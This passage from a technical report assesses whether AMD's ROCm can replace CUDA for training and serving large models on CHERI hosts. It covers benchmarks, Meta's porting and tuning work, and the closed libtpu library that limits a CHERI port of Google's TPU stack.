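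HIP programs, like CUDA programs, mix host and GPU code, and on a CHERI host the two would use pointers of different sizes. AMD's compiler and CHERI's are both modified versions of LLVM, so a developer could combine them and add support for converting the structures that the host and GPU share, but this would take substantial compiler work. An operator who serves one model could avoid that work by compiling the GPU code in advance on an ordinary machine, as long as the structures that code shares with the host contain no pointers.

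The host code in AMD's math libraries is mostly ordinary C++, and PyTorch already supports ROCm. Someone porting PyTorch to CHERI would have to recompile it and fix the CHERI errors, but would not have to write a new GPU backend, which would be the largest job in extending CUDA++.

### Training and serving large models

ROCm's reputation for poor performance comes largely from the MI300X, an older data-center GPU. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an independent benchmark where the MI300X reached about 620 TFLOPS, less than half of the 1,307 that AMD advertised. Nvidia's H100 was faster in practice despite a lower theoretical peak, which the survey attributes to AMD's immature libraries. In *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), the MI300X was also generally slower than the H100 in training tests, and often took up to 15 minutes to begin training.

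A team could still train a large model on the MI300X if it was prepared to write some of the GPU code itself. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes ZAYA1, a language model that the company Zyphra trained on 12 trillion tokens using AMD's GPUs and networking. Zyphra wrote several of its own GPU routines to get competitive speed.

Results for the newer MI350X are much stronger. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) report in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* that Meta trains its recommendation models on tens of thousands of these GPUs. Across a representative set of those models, the MI350X averaged 101% of the throughput of Nvidia's B200.

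That figure comes from researchers at Meta and AMD. Meta runs the MI350X at 1,000 watts but limits the B200 to 750, below its usual 1,000, so that it can cool the B200 with air. The team also changed its models to use the MI350X's larger memory (288 gigabytes, against the B200's 180), which made training 20% faster. The result shows that a determined buyer can match Nvidia's performance with AMD chips in its own data centers, but a buyer who simply moved existing programs to AMD would probably do worse.

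Zhang and colleagues' recommendation models use many irregular matrix sizes, which AMD's libraries still handle less well than cuBLAS. This weakness may matter less for language models, whose matrix sizes are more uniform. Zhang and colleagues say they have optimised language-model training on clusters of more than 2,000 MI350X GPUs, but they give no speeds for it. The MI350X also lacks hardware for TF32, a number format that some training programs use, and has to emulate it.

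The evidence for serving models is better. Meta began using the MI300X for this in 2024 and now has hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs for inference. More than 60% of its production model types, weighted by the computing resources they use, can run on AMD hardware. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) lists Llama, Meta's language model, among the models that Meta serves on the MI300X. Other large buyers are also adopting AMD hardware. *AMD launches full-stack compute for agentic AI* (Davison, 2026) reports that AMD had its Helios rack systems in production by July 2026, with deployments planned at gigawatt scale. *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet* (Singal, 2026) describes an early deployment at Microsoft.

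ROCm can therefore realistically replace CUDA for serving large language models. It can also train them, though nobody seems to have published a comparison with Nvidia's newest GPUs at the largest scale.

### The cost of leaving CUDA

Moving a program from CUDA to ROCm starts with AMD's tools that rewrite CUDA source code for HIP, for instance by replacing `cudaMalloc` with `hipMalloc`. At Meta, AI agents then compile the result and fix errors until the build succeeds. If a program uses an obscure CUDA library that ROCm lacks, the agents can write replacements for the missing functions.

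The translated program may still be slow. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-center GPUs use groups of 64, so a routine that assumes 32 can leave half of each group idle. In Meta's case, all the later tuning made training up to 1.5 times as fast as a direct port.

One example of this tuning is a routine that checks for invalid table entries. In the original version, every thread that found an error updated one shared counter. The MI350X consists of several smaller chips that have to coordinate each update, so thousands of threads waited for each other. Meta's version divides the threads into blocks of 1,024. Each block adds up its own counts in ten rounds, combining pairs of numbers each time, and then updates the shared counter once. This cut the number of updates from about a million to about a thousand. When 10% of the entries were invalid, the running time fell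 from 9 milliseconds to 2.1.

RCCL needed similar work. It inherited a method from NCCL that sends small messages in 128-byte units, but AMD's cache lines hold only 64 bytes, so each unit was split in two. The team designed a 64-byte unit with 56 bytes of data and an 8-byte flag that signals the data's arrival to the receiver. Some operations then ran twice as fast. This and other changes took RCCL from half the speed of NCCL to within 10% to 15% of it.

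Few operators could staff an effort on this scale, since the paper alone has 58 authors. But Meta contributed its improvements to PyTorch, ROCm and Triton, a language for writing GPU programs, so others can use them. A company may also have reasons to switch to AMD that are unrelated to CHERI. Meta wanted lower costs and less dependence on one supplier. A company that already runs its models on AMD hardware would pay extra only for the CHERI port and the capability-protected server.

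### Google's TPU

A company that designs its own accelerator can avoid needing another company's permission. Google's TPU is the best-known example, and Zhang and colleagues also list chips from Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Google controls the TPU's driver, runtime and firmware, so it could compile all the host software as pure-capability code and change the firmware wherever CHERI required it. Google also designs Arm server processors, although it has announced none with capabilities. Google's customers can recompile JAX, its open-source machine-learning framework, and XLA, its open-source compiler, but Google supplies libtpu, the library that operates the chip, only as a binary. A company that rents TPUs would therefore need Google's help with a CHERI port, much as Nvidia's customers need Nvidia's.
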